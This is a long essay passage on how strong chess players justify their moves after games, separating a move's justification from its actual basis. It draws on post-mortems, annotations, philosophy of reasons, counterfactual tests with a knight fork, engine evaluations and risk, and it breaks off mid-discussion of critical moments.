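# How strong chess players justify their moves, and what that suggests for explaining machine decisions

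## Background: chess decisions, after-game analysis and chess-playing machines

Strong chess players habitually explain their moves after a game. They say which side they thought stood better, what they feared, and which sequences of moves they worked out before choosing. They may tell the opponent across the board, talk to journalists, or write notes to the published game. A reason they give can be a justification, which is a consideration that counts in favour of the move whether or not the player had it in mind. It can also be a report of the move's basis, which is whatever actually led the player to choose it. A player may offer an excellent justification that had nothing to do with the choice, and may also have chosen a move for a reason that turns out to be wrong.

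Computer programs that play chess or write about it can also produce convincing explanations that do not match how they chose their moves. Chess is well suited to studying both human and machine explanations because both players can see the whole position, anyone can list the legal moves, and a strong program can check the quality of a move without relying on the player's stated reasons.

### Moves and candidate moves

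White and Black move in turn on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, which is an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop, or when the opponent expects to lose and resigns. *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), gives the rules for recording moves. Each square's label combines a letter for its column (a to h, from White's left to right) with a number for its row (1 to 8, starting from White's side). Capital letters stand for the pieces: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, and N for knight, because K already stands for the king. Pawns have no letter. An x marks a capture, + a check (an attack on the king) and # checkmate.

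Nf7+ means that a knight moves to the square f7 and gives check. A knight moves two squares in a straight line and one to the side, so from f7 it attacks d8 and h8, among other squares. If Black's king is on h8 and the queen is on d8, the knight attacks both at once. Black has to deal with the check first, and unless Black can capture the knight, White takes the queen on the next move. That is a good reason for playing Nf7+, but the notation doesn't record it, because it has signs for captures, checks and even draw offers but none for a move's purpose.

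Each move number covers one turn by each side. "23. Qg4" is White's 23rd move, and three dots, as in "23…Na4", show that the move is Black's. When two knights could reach the same square, an extra letter or number shows which one moved, so "Ngf3" means that the knight from the g column moved to f3.

The starting position offers 20 legal moves, and most later positions offer more. Players don't examine them all. They pick out a few candidate moves that seem worth a closer look, often four to six, and work through what might follow each. Alexander Kotov, a Soviet grandmaster (the highest title in chess), gave the practice its name in his book *Think Like a Grandmaster* and advised players to analyse the candidates one at a time. Players choose candidates before doing most of the calculation, and that choice limits what they can later explain. They can usually say why they preferred one candidate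 to another, but can say much less about the thirty or so moves they never considered.

Players also have limited time to think. In the 2026 World Championship match in Geneva between the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, and the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, each player has two hours for the first 40 moves, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). That averages three minutes a move, but players use the time very unevenly. In the tenth game, Gukesh thought for over twenty minutes before pushing a pawn on move 10, as Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) recounts. Other moves take almost no thought during the game because the player has prepared them at home. Defector describes months of memorising opening variations, along with the separate work of understanding why the prepared moves are supposed to be good. When a player follows this preparation,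 the choice of move rests largely on memory, even if the player can also give a sound justification for it. Some reasons for a choice do not concern the position. After the first game, Sindarov told reporters that a solid opening had suited a first world championship encounter.

### The post-mortem

Players call the spoken review of a game a post-mortem. The Chess.com glossary entry *Post Mortem* defines it as the two players' analysis of their game right after playing it, a habit common among grandmasters and found at every level. In *Chess*, the columnist Lyman (2015) described the players going through the game again move by move, and valued the rare look this gives into how another player thinks, including their hesitations and fears.

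After-game analysis is an unusual setting for giving reasons because the opponent is present, and has just spent hours on the same positions while wanting the opposite result. If one player says "I couldn't take the pawn, your rook gets in", the other can put the pieces back, play the capture and show that the rook gets in but achieves nothing. False claims about the position rarely survive this kind of checking. Claims about the player's own thinking are much harder to contest, because showing that a feared attack did not work does not show that the player never feared it. The opponent has at most indirect evidence, such as a long think over a decision the player now describes as easy.

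Players also have motives other than candour in a post-mortem. In *Bronstein, Korchnoi, Ivanchuk*, the English grandmaster Speelman (2020) says he treats it as a cordial exchange of ideas, though he admits to showing off a little with variations he saw during the game. In his experience, others try to maintain their dominance for the next time they play the same opponent. Some very strong players give obviously unrealistic assessments, always claiming they had a good position unless something dreadful happened, whatever they really think. Speelman had also heard that Viktor Korchnoi, twice a challenger for the world title, used to prepare post-mortem insults before the game to suit each possible result. A post-mortem is therefore better evidence about the chess than about what the players were thinking.

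Players do sometimes candidly admit misjudgments. In that tenth game in Geneva, Gukesh played 17. Ng5, offering a rook for a lesser piece to get an attack. Lichess reported that Sindarov, who had allowed the move, called it "smart" and said he had not evaluated it correctly. The remark gave Sindarov no advantage over Gukesh, which is some reason to believe it.

### Annotation

An annotation is a written note on a game, by a player or by somebody else, and usually combines symbols, words and alternative moves. Annotators attach six symbols to individual moves:

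| Symbol | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| !! | an outstanding move, usually hard to find |
| ! | a good move, especially a surprising or skilful one |
| !? | an interesting or risky move whose worth is unclear |
| ?! | a dubious move, though perhaps hard to refute |
| ? | a mistake |
| ?? | a blunder, often one that loses the game |

Other signs describe the position as a whole. An equals sign means that the chances are level, +/− that White is clearly better, −/+ that Black is clearly better, and ∞ that the position is unclear. The Greek letter Δ, short for "with the idea", marks the purpose of a move.

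Annotators disagree about when a move deserves a symbol, and most are less strict than John Nunn or Robert Hübner. Writing on endgames where exact analysis can determine the result, Nunn reserved "!" for the only move that keeps a win or a draw, however obvious the move. Hübner used no exclamation marks at all because, he argued, they express only the commentator's excitement.

A move from the sixth game in Geneva shows how the parts of an annotation fit together. Sindarov won with Black in 25 moves (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 6*, 2026), and put a knight on a4 on move 23. In *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, Shahade (2026) gave the move as "23…Na4!" and commented that it wins at once because b2 is the linchpin of the position, and that 24. b3? fails to 24…Ncb2.

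The exclamation mark is the verdict. The verbal reason is that White's whole position depends on the square b2, so one more attacker there is decisive. The moves at the end are the supporting line, a specific sequence that tests the reason. White's natural try is to push the pawn from b2 to b3, where it attacks both black knights, on a4 and c4. Black answers by moving the c4 knight to b2, which the pawn has just left (the "c" in "Ncb2" shows which knight moves, since either could go there). Shahade ends the line there and trusts the reader to see that White is lost. A beginner may well not see it, and would need several more moves.

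Shahade adds that players easily miss such a move because they are trained to look for checks and captures, and Na4 is neither. This comment explains why the move is instructive but doesn't show that it is strong. Shahade was also writing about another person's move, so the note can be right in every detail without describing how Sindarov found it.

In the same article, Shahade gives an exclamation mark to 13…Rxf3, an earlier rook sacrifice by Sindarov, while conceding that the move does not win. Shahade admires Sindarov's readiness to take a risk when already ahead in the match. The same symbol therefore marks both a move that decides the game and a move that shows nerve, which lends some support to Hübner's complaint.

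Annotators usually know the result and often have a computer's help, so their analysis can be better than the player's during the game. Others can also correct it decades later. In *My 60 Memorable Games* (1969), the American champion Bobby Fischer concluded, after the longest analysis in the book, that he had missed a win against the Soviet world champion Mikhail Botvinnik. Botvinnik later disputed this with a refutation found by his 13-year-old pupil Garry Kasparov. The refutation challenged Fischer's claim that he could have won, but not his account of what he was thinking during the game.

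### Engines and language models

Discussions of chess moves now involve two very different kinds of program. One kind, the engine, chooses moves by searching possible continuations, scoring positions, or both. Stockfish, a widely used open-source engine, is stronger than any human player, and its developers say the gap is now too large to measure properly on the rating scale used for people.

For a given position, an engine returns a number and a line of moves. The number measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, though programs often display it in pawns. A score of +1.50 means that White is ahead by 150 centipawns, and a minus sign means that Black is ahead. Originally, 100 centipawns were worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the unit to results, so that an advantage of 1.00 now corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning. They derived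 this scale from fast games that the engine played against itself, so a human with the same advantage against another human may have quite different chances.

The line, called the principal variation, is the sequence of best moves the engine expects from both sides. It can change as the search continues. Plychess' *Stockfish Depth, Evaluation, and PV Explained* (2026) recommends using it to learn how to refute a bad move, and counts a drop in the evaluation from +0.8 to −1.2 after White's move as a blunder.

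This output has equivalents of the verdict and the supporting line in Shahade's note on Na4, but not of the remark about b2 that comes between them. Stockfish supplies only evaluations and a best move. Chess websites add the labels "blunder" and "brilliant" by their own rules.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a position and a request, it can write down a move and a paragraph of reasons for it, which an engine does not provide. It uses the vocabulary of human annotators, such as weak squares, exposed kings and pressure on b2. But a fluent paragraph is not evidence of strong play, because the model may give a persuasive reason for a poor or illegal move. Its strength therefore has to be measured separately, in the same way as for people and engines. The model plays many games against opponents of known strength, and its rating is calculated from the results.

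Many language models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. In a chess problem, the model may list candidate moves, follow a few lines and then choose a move. Unlike an annotation, this text comes before the move, but that alone does not show that the move depended on it.

### What "why?" can ask

Someone who asks "why did you play that?" may want to know whether the move was good, what led the player to it, or how to make sense of it. These questions can have very different answers. In the fifth game in Geneva, for example, Gukesh, playing Black, offered to exchange queens with 31…Qd2.

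The move was bad. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls it the first major mistake of the match because the exchange led to a lost rook endgame. Anyone with an engine can check this, and what Gukesh said afterwards doesn't change it.

It is less certain why Gukesh chose the exchange. At the press conference, Gukesh described missing a five-move line in which White's rook gives check on a8 and drops back to a5, after which White's king reaches the centre in time to win. Shahade, who reported this, calls the mistake a case of "traditis", a compulsion to trade pieces under pressure. The two accounts are compatible. Missing the line explains why Gukesh did not reject the exchange, but not why it was attractive. An urge to simplify could explain that, and could also have cut the calculation short. An engine can confirm that the missed line wins, but it cannot show whether Gukesh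 missed it or felt such an urge.

The most helpful explanation depends on the listener. Another grandmaster would probably want the five-move line and could do without the word "traditis". Shahade was writing for average players, most of whom would not find that line in their own games either. The advice to them was to examine their attitude to tension and assume that they trade too often under pressure. That advice may improve their chess more than the exact refutation would, and it would still be useful even if Gukesh had felt no compulsion to trade.

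## A good reason for a move and the reason it was played

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, separates three kinds of reason that can answer the question "why?" A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that somebody acts on. An explanatory reason explains why the person acted, and it may be something that neither favoured the action nor crossed the person's mind.

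The same fact can play more than one of these roles. In one of the entry's examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be why the minister introduces it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax only to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company, even though the reduction in obesity would still be a good reason for it.

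Shakespeare's Othello shows how motivating and explanatory reasons can differ. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so his false belief explains the killing, not any infidelity. Chess has many such cases. When Gukesh offered the losing queen exchange in Geneva, overlooking the rook check helped to explain his choice, but it was not something he weighed. The same goes for the urge to simplify that Shahade suspected.

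A justification, as defined earlier, is a normative reason, so it has to be true. If a line fails, "this line wins" does not count in favour of the move, however sure the player was. A reasonable mistake may show that the player chose sensibly, and some philosophers call it a "subjective" reason, but it does not make the move any better. A justification can also be outweighed. Winning a pawn counts in favour of a capture even when the capture allows checkmate, which matters far more.

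Philosophers disagree about whether a fact can be a reason for someone who is unable to know it. If it can't, a winning line that only an engine could find gives a human player no reason to play it. That restriction makes sense when deciding whether to blame the player, but less sense in annotation, which often aims to find out which move was best.

A player's motivating reasons for a move are the considerations the player acted on. The actual basis of the move includes those reasons and any habits, fears and oversights that helped produce it.

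### One move, three players

Suppose White has a king on g1, a bishop on c4, a knight on e5 and pawns on d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on d8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White plays Nf7+, the double attack on king and queen described earlier, which players call a fork. Black can only move the king to g8, so the knight takes the queen and White wins easily.

Three players reach this position, and all of them play Nf7+.

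Anna sees that the knight will win the queen, and plays the move for that reason.

Ben puts a knight on f7 out of habit whenever it gives check there, without calculating. Ben discovers only after the game that the move won the queen by force.

Clara thinks that Nf7 is checkmate, and she never looked at the queen. The move isn't checkmate, because the king can escape to g8. The bishop on c4 covered that square until the knight moved to f7 and blocked the diagonal. Black's own pawns block the king's other two escape squares.

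Afterwards each of them says, "I played Nf7+ because it wins the queen." The move does win the queen in all three cases, and that is a good reason to play it. But only Anna played it for that reason. Ben and Clara are giving a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason found after the choice and presented as its basis. They are not necessarily lying, since they may have come to believe it.

An older entry on the same subject, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, gives an example close to Clara's. Lancelot supports a rainforest campaign because he wants to impress Guinevere, who is not impressed by such things. The campaign may still deserve support, but its merits played no part in his decision.

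To tell Anna from Ben and Clara, one has to know what the "because" in their sentence requires.

### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Seeing the fork before moving doesn't make it the reason for the move. Anna saw it beforehand and Ben didn't, but a fourth player, Dan, has Ben's habit and also notices the fork before he moves. Dan wants to win the queen and knows that Nf7+ does it. He still plays the move out of habit, and the thought about the queen has no influence.

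The philosopher Donald Davidson built an argument on cases like this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Anna wants to win the queen and believes that Nf7+ will win it. This desire and belief show what counted in favour of the move from Anna's point of view.

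Dan has the same desire and belief and makes the same move. But a person can have a desire and belief that make an action reasonable and still not act because of them. We therefore need to explain the difference between "Dan wanted the queen and played Nf7+" and "Dan played Nf7+ because he wanted the queen". Davidson answered that the desire and belief must cause the action, and he saw no satisfactory alternative. His argument therefore depends on how weak the rival accounts are.

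Many philosophers at the time objected that causes need laws, and that no law connects reasons with actions. There is indeed no law that a player who sees a fork will play it. Davidson replied that someone who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may be about neurons rather than reasons.

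Davidson also accepted that people can be wrong about their own reasons, especially when they have two and like one better. Someone who poisons a man may sincerely believe the motive was to spare him pain, when it was really to be rid of him. What later looks like *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time. Annotations make this mistake more likely, since they tend to give a single reason for a move that the player may have weighed in several ways.

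The reason must also cause the move in the right way. Suppose the sight of the fork excites Dan so much that the knight slips and lands on f7. Dan's wish to win the queen caused the knight to land there, but Dan did not play the move for that reason. Davidson conceded that attitude, belief and causation do not fully define acting for a reason. Nobody has found an agreed way to say which causal routes are the right ones.

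### A reply without causes

The main opposing view is that people can tell which of a person's reasons they acted on without looking for causes. In *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, Kietzmann (2022) assembles this view from the work of the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright.

Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge is that people usually know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves or working it out. The reason someone acts on is the one they know in this way. If asked in the middle of the move, Anna could say at once that she was playing it to win the queen.

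Self-deception is a problem for this. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to a friend in difficulty and sincerely thinks it is to help, but really wants to appear generous. On von Wright's later view, the reason that moved someone like Adrian is the one that best fits what else is known of the person's character, opinions and conduct, ideally in an account that the person would come to accept. On this view, no hidden causal fact makes the account true.

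Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own theory of how we understand other people works in the same way. The interpreter looks for the most coherent story and only afterwards calls the reason in it a cause. This describes most post-mortems fairly well. For example, a player who knows Ben's games might say "you always put a knight there", and Ben might laugh and agree.

Two players can have the same style and sincerely give the same account of a move, even though one of them would have played it with or without the fork. The players still seem to differ in a way that would be lost if the best story were all there is to an explanation. The difference would show in what they played if the queen stood on another square. A follower of von Wright can accept this evidence as one more fact about the player that the story has to fit, so we can test a player's explanation without first deciding whether reasons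 are causes.

### Taking the consideration away

If Anna played Nf7+ because it wins the queen, this usually implies that she would not have played it if it didn't win the queen and everything else were the same. To test whether that was her reason, one can move a piece so that Nf7+ no longer wins the queen and see whether she still plays it.

If the black queen were on b8 instead of d8, the knight on f7 would no longer attack it, but the check would still be legal and Clara's supposed mate would look exactly the same. If the queen stayed on d8 and the white bishop were on e2, the fork would still work, but nobody could think that the bishop covers g8.

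| Player | Actual basis of Nf7+ | Queen on b8 | Bishop on e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | saw that it wins the queen | looks for another move | still plays Nf7+ |
| Ben | habit | still plays Nf7+ | still plays Nf7+ |
| Clara | thought it was mate | still plays Nf7+ | looks for another move |

The three players gave the same explanation, but their choices now differ. The second shift matters as much as the first because it shows what Clara relied on, while moving the queen shows only what Clara didn't rely on.

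In practice nobody can rerun the original decision. Ben has now analysed the position and knows about the fork, so he would no longer choose as he did during the game. A tester has to use fresh positions, or different players of similar strength, so the results show how such players tend to choose, which is weaker evidence about one move in one game. Psychologists have nevertheless run an experiment on strong players that depends on moving a single bishop, and researchers use the same kind of test on language models.

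### Choices with more than one sufficient cause

A fifth player, Eva, has Ben's habit and also sees the fork. Both lead her to play Nf7+, and either alone would have been enough. If the queen stands on b8, Eva still plays Nf7+ out of habit, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that winning the queen was not one of her reasons.

Philosophers call such a choice overdetermined, and have studied the same problem for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares an overdetermined belief to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Both the corner legs and the middle leg help hold the table up, but it would stay up with only the corner legs or only the middle one.

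The obvious fix is to remove the other cause as well. Kevin McCain's account of what a belief is based on requires that the reasons still be enough to produce the belief when every other direct cause is removed. In chess, this means asking what Eva would play if a coach had cured the habit. Eva would still play Nf7+ to win the queen, so the fork meets the condition.

Unfortunately, Dan passes the test too. Dan noticed the fork and wanted the queen, but the habit produced the move. Without the habit, Dan would have played Nf7+ for the queen. Dan and Eva therefore make the same choices in every version: Nf7+ without the fork, Nf7+ without the habit, and some other move without either. McCain's account tells them apart because it also requires the reason to be an actual cause, but the test was meant to find out whether it was.

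Some philosophers would say Dan's reason counts anyway. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who comes to believe a client is innocent by reading cards, and later finds a complicated but sound argument for it. The lawyer accepts the argument, but the crimes are so horrible that only faith in the cards can sustain the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate this by counting a reason as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent.

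Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's rule with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long a swing takes. The student could also have calculated the length from the time. Tolliver argued that, under Swain's rule, the student's belief about the length would then rest on the belief about the time, even though the student got the length by measuring. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Dan. A reason that would have been enough to produce a move may not have played a part in producing it. When a player has both a strong habit and a good reason, we may not be able to tell from the player's choices which of them produced the move.

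### Shifts that change too much

The test's other weakness is that it requires everything else to stay the same. That hardly ever happens on a chessboard, because each piece attacks, defends and blocks several squares at once.

If the tester puts the queen on e8, one square from d8, the knight on f7 no longer attacks it. But after the king goes to g8, the knight can jump to d6, attacking the queen and uncovering a check from the bishop. If the queen takes the knight on f7 instead, the bishop takes the queen. So Nf7+ still wins the queen in a different way, and Anna may well play it. A tester who missed this would conclude that Anna had never cared about the queen.

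The opposite error is just as easy to make. With the queen on d7, the fork is gone, but the knight on e5 can take the queen, and even Ben would probably do that. Ben's change of move would then look like evidence that the fork had been Ben's reason.

Putting the queen on b8 is better, but it changes more than the fork. The queen attacks the pawn on d4 from d8 but not from b8, so a player who had been worried about that pawn might also choose a different move. A careful tester would use several positions that remove the fork in different ways, and others that keep the fork but change other features. If players abandon Nf7+ only when the fork is missing, they were probably playing for the fork.

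This works best for a reason that depends on only a few pieces, such as a fork. Reasons like "My king was in danger" or "I stood better" may depend on most of the board, and changing the position to make one of them false will usually also change which moves are good.

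## Judgements of advantage and risk as reasons

Players often explain a move by saying which side stood better. They may say they turned down a draw because they stood better, or gave up a pawn to complicate the game because they stood worse. Such reasons combine observations that anyone can check with a judgement about how much each one matters.

### What "White is better" claims

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Someone who calls White slightly better must therefore be talking about chances. They may mean that White probably has a forced win that nobody can calculate to the end, or that White would score more than Black if two people of equal strength played on.

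A player can truthfully say "I was better" about a position that is a theoretical draw. For example, a rook and bishop against a lone rook is usually a draw with perfect defence, but defending is so difficult that even grandmasters sometimes lose.

New in Chess' *Applying Logic in Chess*, an instructional book, estimates that a position an engine scores at +0.50 is a forced win with perfect play a little less than half the time, rising to nearly 80 per cent at +1.00 and about 95 per cent at +2.00. On Stockfish's present scale, described earlier, a score of 1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which engine produced it.

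In the book, an advantage must also last, so White is not better if a few accurate replies would end White's threats. This is stricter than ordinary usage. Many annotators would call White better because of a lead in development, even if White had to use it at once.

### Features, weights and verdicts

Players usually support a verdict with five kinds of feature. Material is the easiest to count. A knight or a bishop is usually valued at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. King safety depends mostly on the pawns in front of the king and on how many enemy pieces can get near it. Pieces are active when they reach useful squares and can join the fighting quickly. Defects in pawn structure tend to last because pawns never move backwards. For example, two pawns of one colour on the same column, called doubled pawns, cannot protect each other. Space is the room behind a player's own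 pawns, and if there is too little of it, the player's pieces get in each other's way.

A player can rarely improve all five at once. In the seventh game of the 1963 World Championship match, Tigran Petrosian captured a knight on c6, and Mikhail Botvinnik, playing Black, had to choose how to recapture. Taking with the d-pawn would have doubled Black's pawns. *Applying Logic in Chess* still recommends it, because the pawn on c6 would have blocked White's bishop on g2 and kept White's knight out of d5, and Black would have developed faster. Botvinnik took with his other knight instead. This avoided doubled pawns, but Black was soon short of space and had no pawn advance to free the position. On move 15 Botvinnik could still have offered a pawn for active play near White's king. The book calls this Black's only chance in the game, which Petrosian won.

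Mohammed al-Sayed made a more drastic trade against Alexei Shirov at Gibraltar in 2013, in a game that The Washington Times (2013) annotated. Al-Sayed, playing Black, gave up a rook for the knight on c3. White recaptured with the b-pawn, and Black's bishop then took a pawn on e4 that the knight had been guarding. By the usual count Black was about one pawn down, but the recapture had broken the pawn cover around White's king on c1. The columnist thought the sacrifice very promising and found a winning continuation that al-Sayed later missed. Shirov won, but that doesn't show that the reasons for the sacrifice were bad.

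Anyone can see at a glance that Black has doubled pawns, but it follows that Black is worse only if the doubled pawns outweigh whatever Black got for them. Words such as "weak" and "exposed" blur the difference between a feature and a verdict because they describe and judge at once. In a post-mortem, an opponent can grant that the pawns are doubled and deny that it matters. A player who says "I was better, I had the two bishops" names a feature without weighing it against the rest of the position. When strong players disagree, it is usually about that weighing.

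Large numbers of games do not settle the weights either. The American author John Watson once published statistics on two bishops against two knights, and the Dutch trainer Willy Hendriks repeated the count with more than 61,000 games. Watson recounts in *John Watson Book Review #103* that the bishops scored 58 per cent. But the players who had them were on average 36 rating points stronger, which by itself predicts 55 per cent, so Hendriks credited the bishops with only about three points. Watson accepted the correction but still thinks the bishops are worth much more, because experienced players mostly let an opponent have them in return for something else, such as space or better pawns. The results therefore measure the bishops' value minus the value of that compensation. Watson admits he has no proof. Moving a single piece to test a player's reason raises the same difficulty, because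 the feature being tested seldom changes alone.

### Whether players judge first or find the move first

Jeremy Silman, an American trainer, teaches players to begin with what he calls imbalances, the important differences between the two sides, such as a bishop against a knight or an advantage in space. Players should then use the imbalances to find a plan and a move. Silman's motto is that players must not look at individual moves, or calculate anything, before they understand the imbalances.

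Hendriks attacked this method in *Move First, Think Later* (2012), which opens with an imaginary training session on a position from a game between Yuri Balashov and Jaime Sunye Neto. The trainer asks for the position's most important characteristics. Paul, a student, says he would play the rook to c6, and if Black takes it, the knight gets to d5. The trainer asks again for the characteristics. Paul repeats the moves and adds that the rook threatens to capture on d6 and that Black seems unable to stop it.

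Hendriks sides with Paul and says that no chess player thinks in the trainer's order. Players see features and moves together, because a feature means nothing without an effective move. Nobody notices that f7 is weak without also noticing a move like Ng5 or Bxf7. Hendriks also accuses chess writers of working backwards. They choose an example whose strongest move they already know, describe the features that suit it, and present the move as the logical result, much as an annotator can fit comments to the result of a game.

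These claims need separate support, because authors could work backwards even if players at the board did think in Silman's order. Hendriks illustrates the most interesting claim, the one about features, with a position of Silman's in which Black has a knight on b6. Silman wants students to see that bishop against knight is the key imbalance. Hendriks replies that calling the knight bad means nothing to a student who doesn't know that White can chase it by pushing the a2 pawn to a4 and a5, or whether the knight can jump to c4.

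This is convincing about what it takes to understand a feature, but less so about how players find moves, and Watson noticed a counterexample in Hendriks's own book. One of Hendriks's pupils won a pawn with a queen capture and missed 25. Be4, a bishop sacrifice that lures away the black pawn blocking White's pawn on d4. The d-pawn can then advance and open a line for White's other bishop, from c3 to the black king on h8. Hendriks explained that the pupil hadn't appreciated the bishop on c3, and that a player has to see its indirect attack before starting to look for ways to clear the line. Watson remarks that this looks a lot like thinking first and moving later.

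Elsewhere Hendriks argued that the only useful remark anyone could make about a certain puzzle was its solution, 33. Qh1. Watson suggested another, which was to look at every move that gives check, captures something or threatens mate. Only three moves worth considering did any of these, and Qh1 was one of them.

Watson otherwise agrees with Hendriks about how people play, and has written for years that "the move is the idea", but he finds the charge against authors a bit overstated. His reservations are mostly about teaching. He argues that beginners face a confusing range of possible moves, and that general principles help orient them even when those principles are "pretty lies". A book that is wrong about how masters think can still improve its readers by keeping them interested and showing them good examples.

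Silman replied along similar lines in a review that shares the book's title, *Move First Think Later*. He concedes that titled players, himself included, choose their moves using stored patterns, which amateurs don't have. He estimates that an aspiring master needs to look through at least 100,000 games, and most students refuse. He intends imbalances as a shortcut. A student who has heard often enough that knights need secure advanced squares will eventually put them there without thinking. He also points out that Hendriks explains moves in the same vocabulary, as does every grandmaster who annotates a game.

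Some experimental evidence supports treating the two groups differently. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players at three skill levels quickly chose a move, then gave other candidates, then gave their best choice. Weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactical positions than with long-term strategic ones, especially under time pressure. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), a replication by Raab, Klenk and colleagues, also links intuitive choices to the kind of position and the player's expertise. So "trust the move you see" may be worse advice for the student Silman has in mind than for a master, at least in tactical positions.

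The three authors nearly agree on how masters themselves find moves, and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand agrees with them. New in Chess, which publishes Hendriks's *Move First, Think Later*, quotes Anand on the book's page as saying that Kotov's orderly analysis sounds lovely as an explanation after the game, but that nobody thinks that way during it. These four accounts aren't independent evidence, because they all come from strong players describing what they notice in their own thinking, and it is in doubt whether strong players can do that accurately.

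Even if Hendriks is right about the order, features of the position may still be part of what led to a move. Suppose Paul thinks of the rook move at once and says only afterwards that d6 was weak. If he would have thought of a different move had Black defended d6 properly, the weakness helped produce the rook move, even though he mentioned it later. If he would have played the rook to c6 anyway, the weakness is a justification he added. Paul thinks of the move first in both cases, so the order of his thoughts doesn't show which is true.

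### From centipawns to winning chances

A judgement of advantage has to become a judgement about results before anyone can compare it with a risk. Lichess makes the conversion with a formula, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

where c is Stockfish's score in centipawns. A level position gives 50 per cent, an advantage of 100 centipawns gives 59.1 and one of 300 gives 75.1. Since the formula gives each side 50 per cent in a level position, and many level games end in draws, the figure makes most sense as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.

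The curve flattens at the ends. A mistake that loses White 300 centipawns in a level position lowers White's figure from 50 to about 25 per cent. The same loss from +1000 to +700 lowers it only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. A player who says "it didn't matter, I was winning anyway" may therefore be right even when the engine reports a large error.

The same advantage helps players more if they can use it. Lichess fitted the formula to games among players rated about 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post by one of the site's users, objects that this understates how well grandmasters score with an advantage in slow games. On Stockfish's own scale, an advantage of 1.00 would give an expected score of 75 per cent if the engine drew every game it didn't win, compared with 59 per cent under the formula.

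### Equal expected scores and unequal risks

According to the blog post *Understanding Risk in Chess*, books on chess strategy rarely discuss risk, although strong players think about it a good deal. Suppose a player has two candidate moves. With the quiet one, the player wins 30 per cent of the time, draws 60 per cent and loses 10 per cent. With the sharp one, the player wins 50 per cent, draws 20 per cent and loses 30 per cent.

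If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the quiet move has an expected score of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, and the sharp move has 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The moves are equally good on average, but the sharp move's results vary more. Their standard deviation, a common measure of risk, is 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the quiet move.

In an ordinary game the player can choose by taste. In the last game of a match, one of the moves may be plainly better:

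| What the player needs | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| The highest expected score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A win, because a draw loses the match | succeeds 30% of the time | succeeds 50% of the time |
| A draw, because a draw wins the match | succeeds 90% of the time | succeeds 70% of the time |

If the match is level and a draw would lead to a tie-break that each player is equally likely to win, the moves are equal again, at 60 per cent each.

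Some tournaments have rules that create this asymmetry. At the World Cup, a knockout event, players still tied after several pairs of games play a last one called Armageddon. White gets five minutes and Black four, but White must win because a draw sends Black through (Carow and Witzig, 2024, *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*). White therefore has a good reason to complicate the position, and Black has an equally good reason to simplify it.

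"I needed a win" is therefore a real justification, although nothing on the board shows it. It is easier to test than most, because one can keep the position the same, tell the player that a draw is enough, and see whether they choose a different move.

### Second-best moves against human opponents

Lichess points out that, for an engine, good moves don't exist. The score is already based on the player finding the best move, so a move can only keep the score or lower it. This account is incomplete for games against people, because the opponent may not find the best reply.

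Suppose that White's best move keeps an advantage of 100 centipawns and is easy for Black to answer. On Lichess's curve, that advantage gives White an expected score of 59.1 per cent. Another move sets Black a difficult problem. If Black finds the only defence, the position is level and White's expected score is 50 per cent. If Black misses it, White is 300 centipawns ahead and the expected score is 75.1 per cent. The engine rates the second move a full pawn below the first, but the second move gives White the better expected score whenever Black's chance of finding the defence is below about 64 per cent.

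Whether it is below 64 per cent depends on who is playing Black and how much time they have. In the World Cup games that Carow and Witzig studied, players lost an average of 14.5 centipawns per move in slow games and 24.3 in the fastest games they tabulated. A move that would be a mistake against a grandmaster with an hour left may be a good choice against the same grandmaster with one minute left. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen has reportedly described choosing the moves that are most unpleasant for his opponent.

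This reason is too convenient. A player who overlooked the best move can say afterwards that the second-best one set more problems for the opponent, and the engine's ranking can't disprove that. It would help to know whether the player had seen the better move, and whether the opponent was short enough of time for the gamble to make sense.

### How hard a position is

Players can just as easily invent difficulty after the game. Jacob Aagaard, a grandmaster and author, teaches players to recognise critical moments and spend their time on them. Hendriks objected that people identify such moments with hindsight, once they know where the game went wrong. On the Quality Chess blog, Aagaard answered that Hendriks had confused a critical moment with a turning point. A turning point is when the evaluation changes, which can happen if a player overlooks a one-move win in a simple position. A critical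 moment is when the problems are complex and failing to solve them will have serious consequences.

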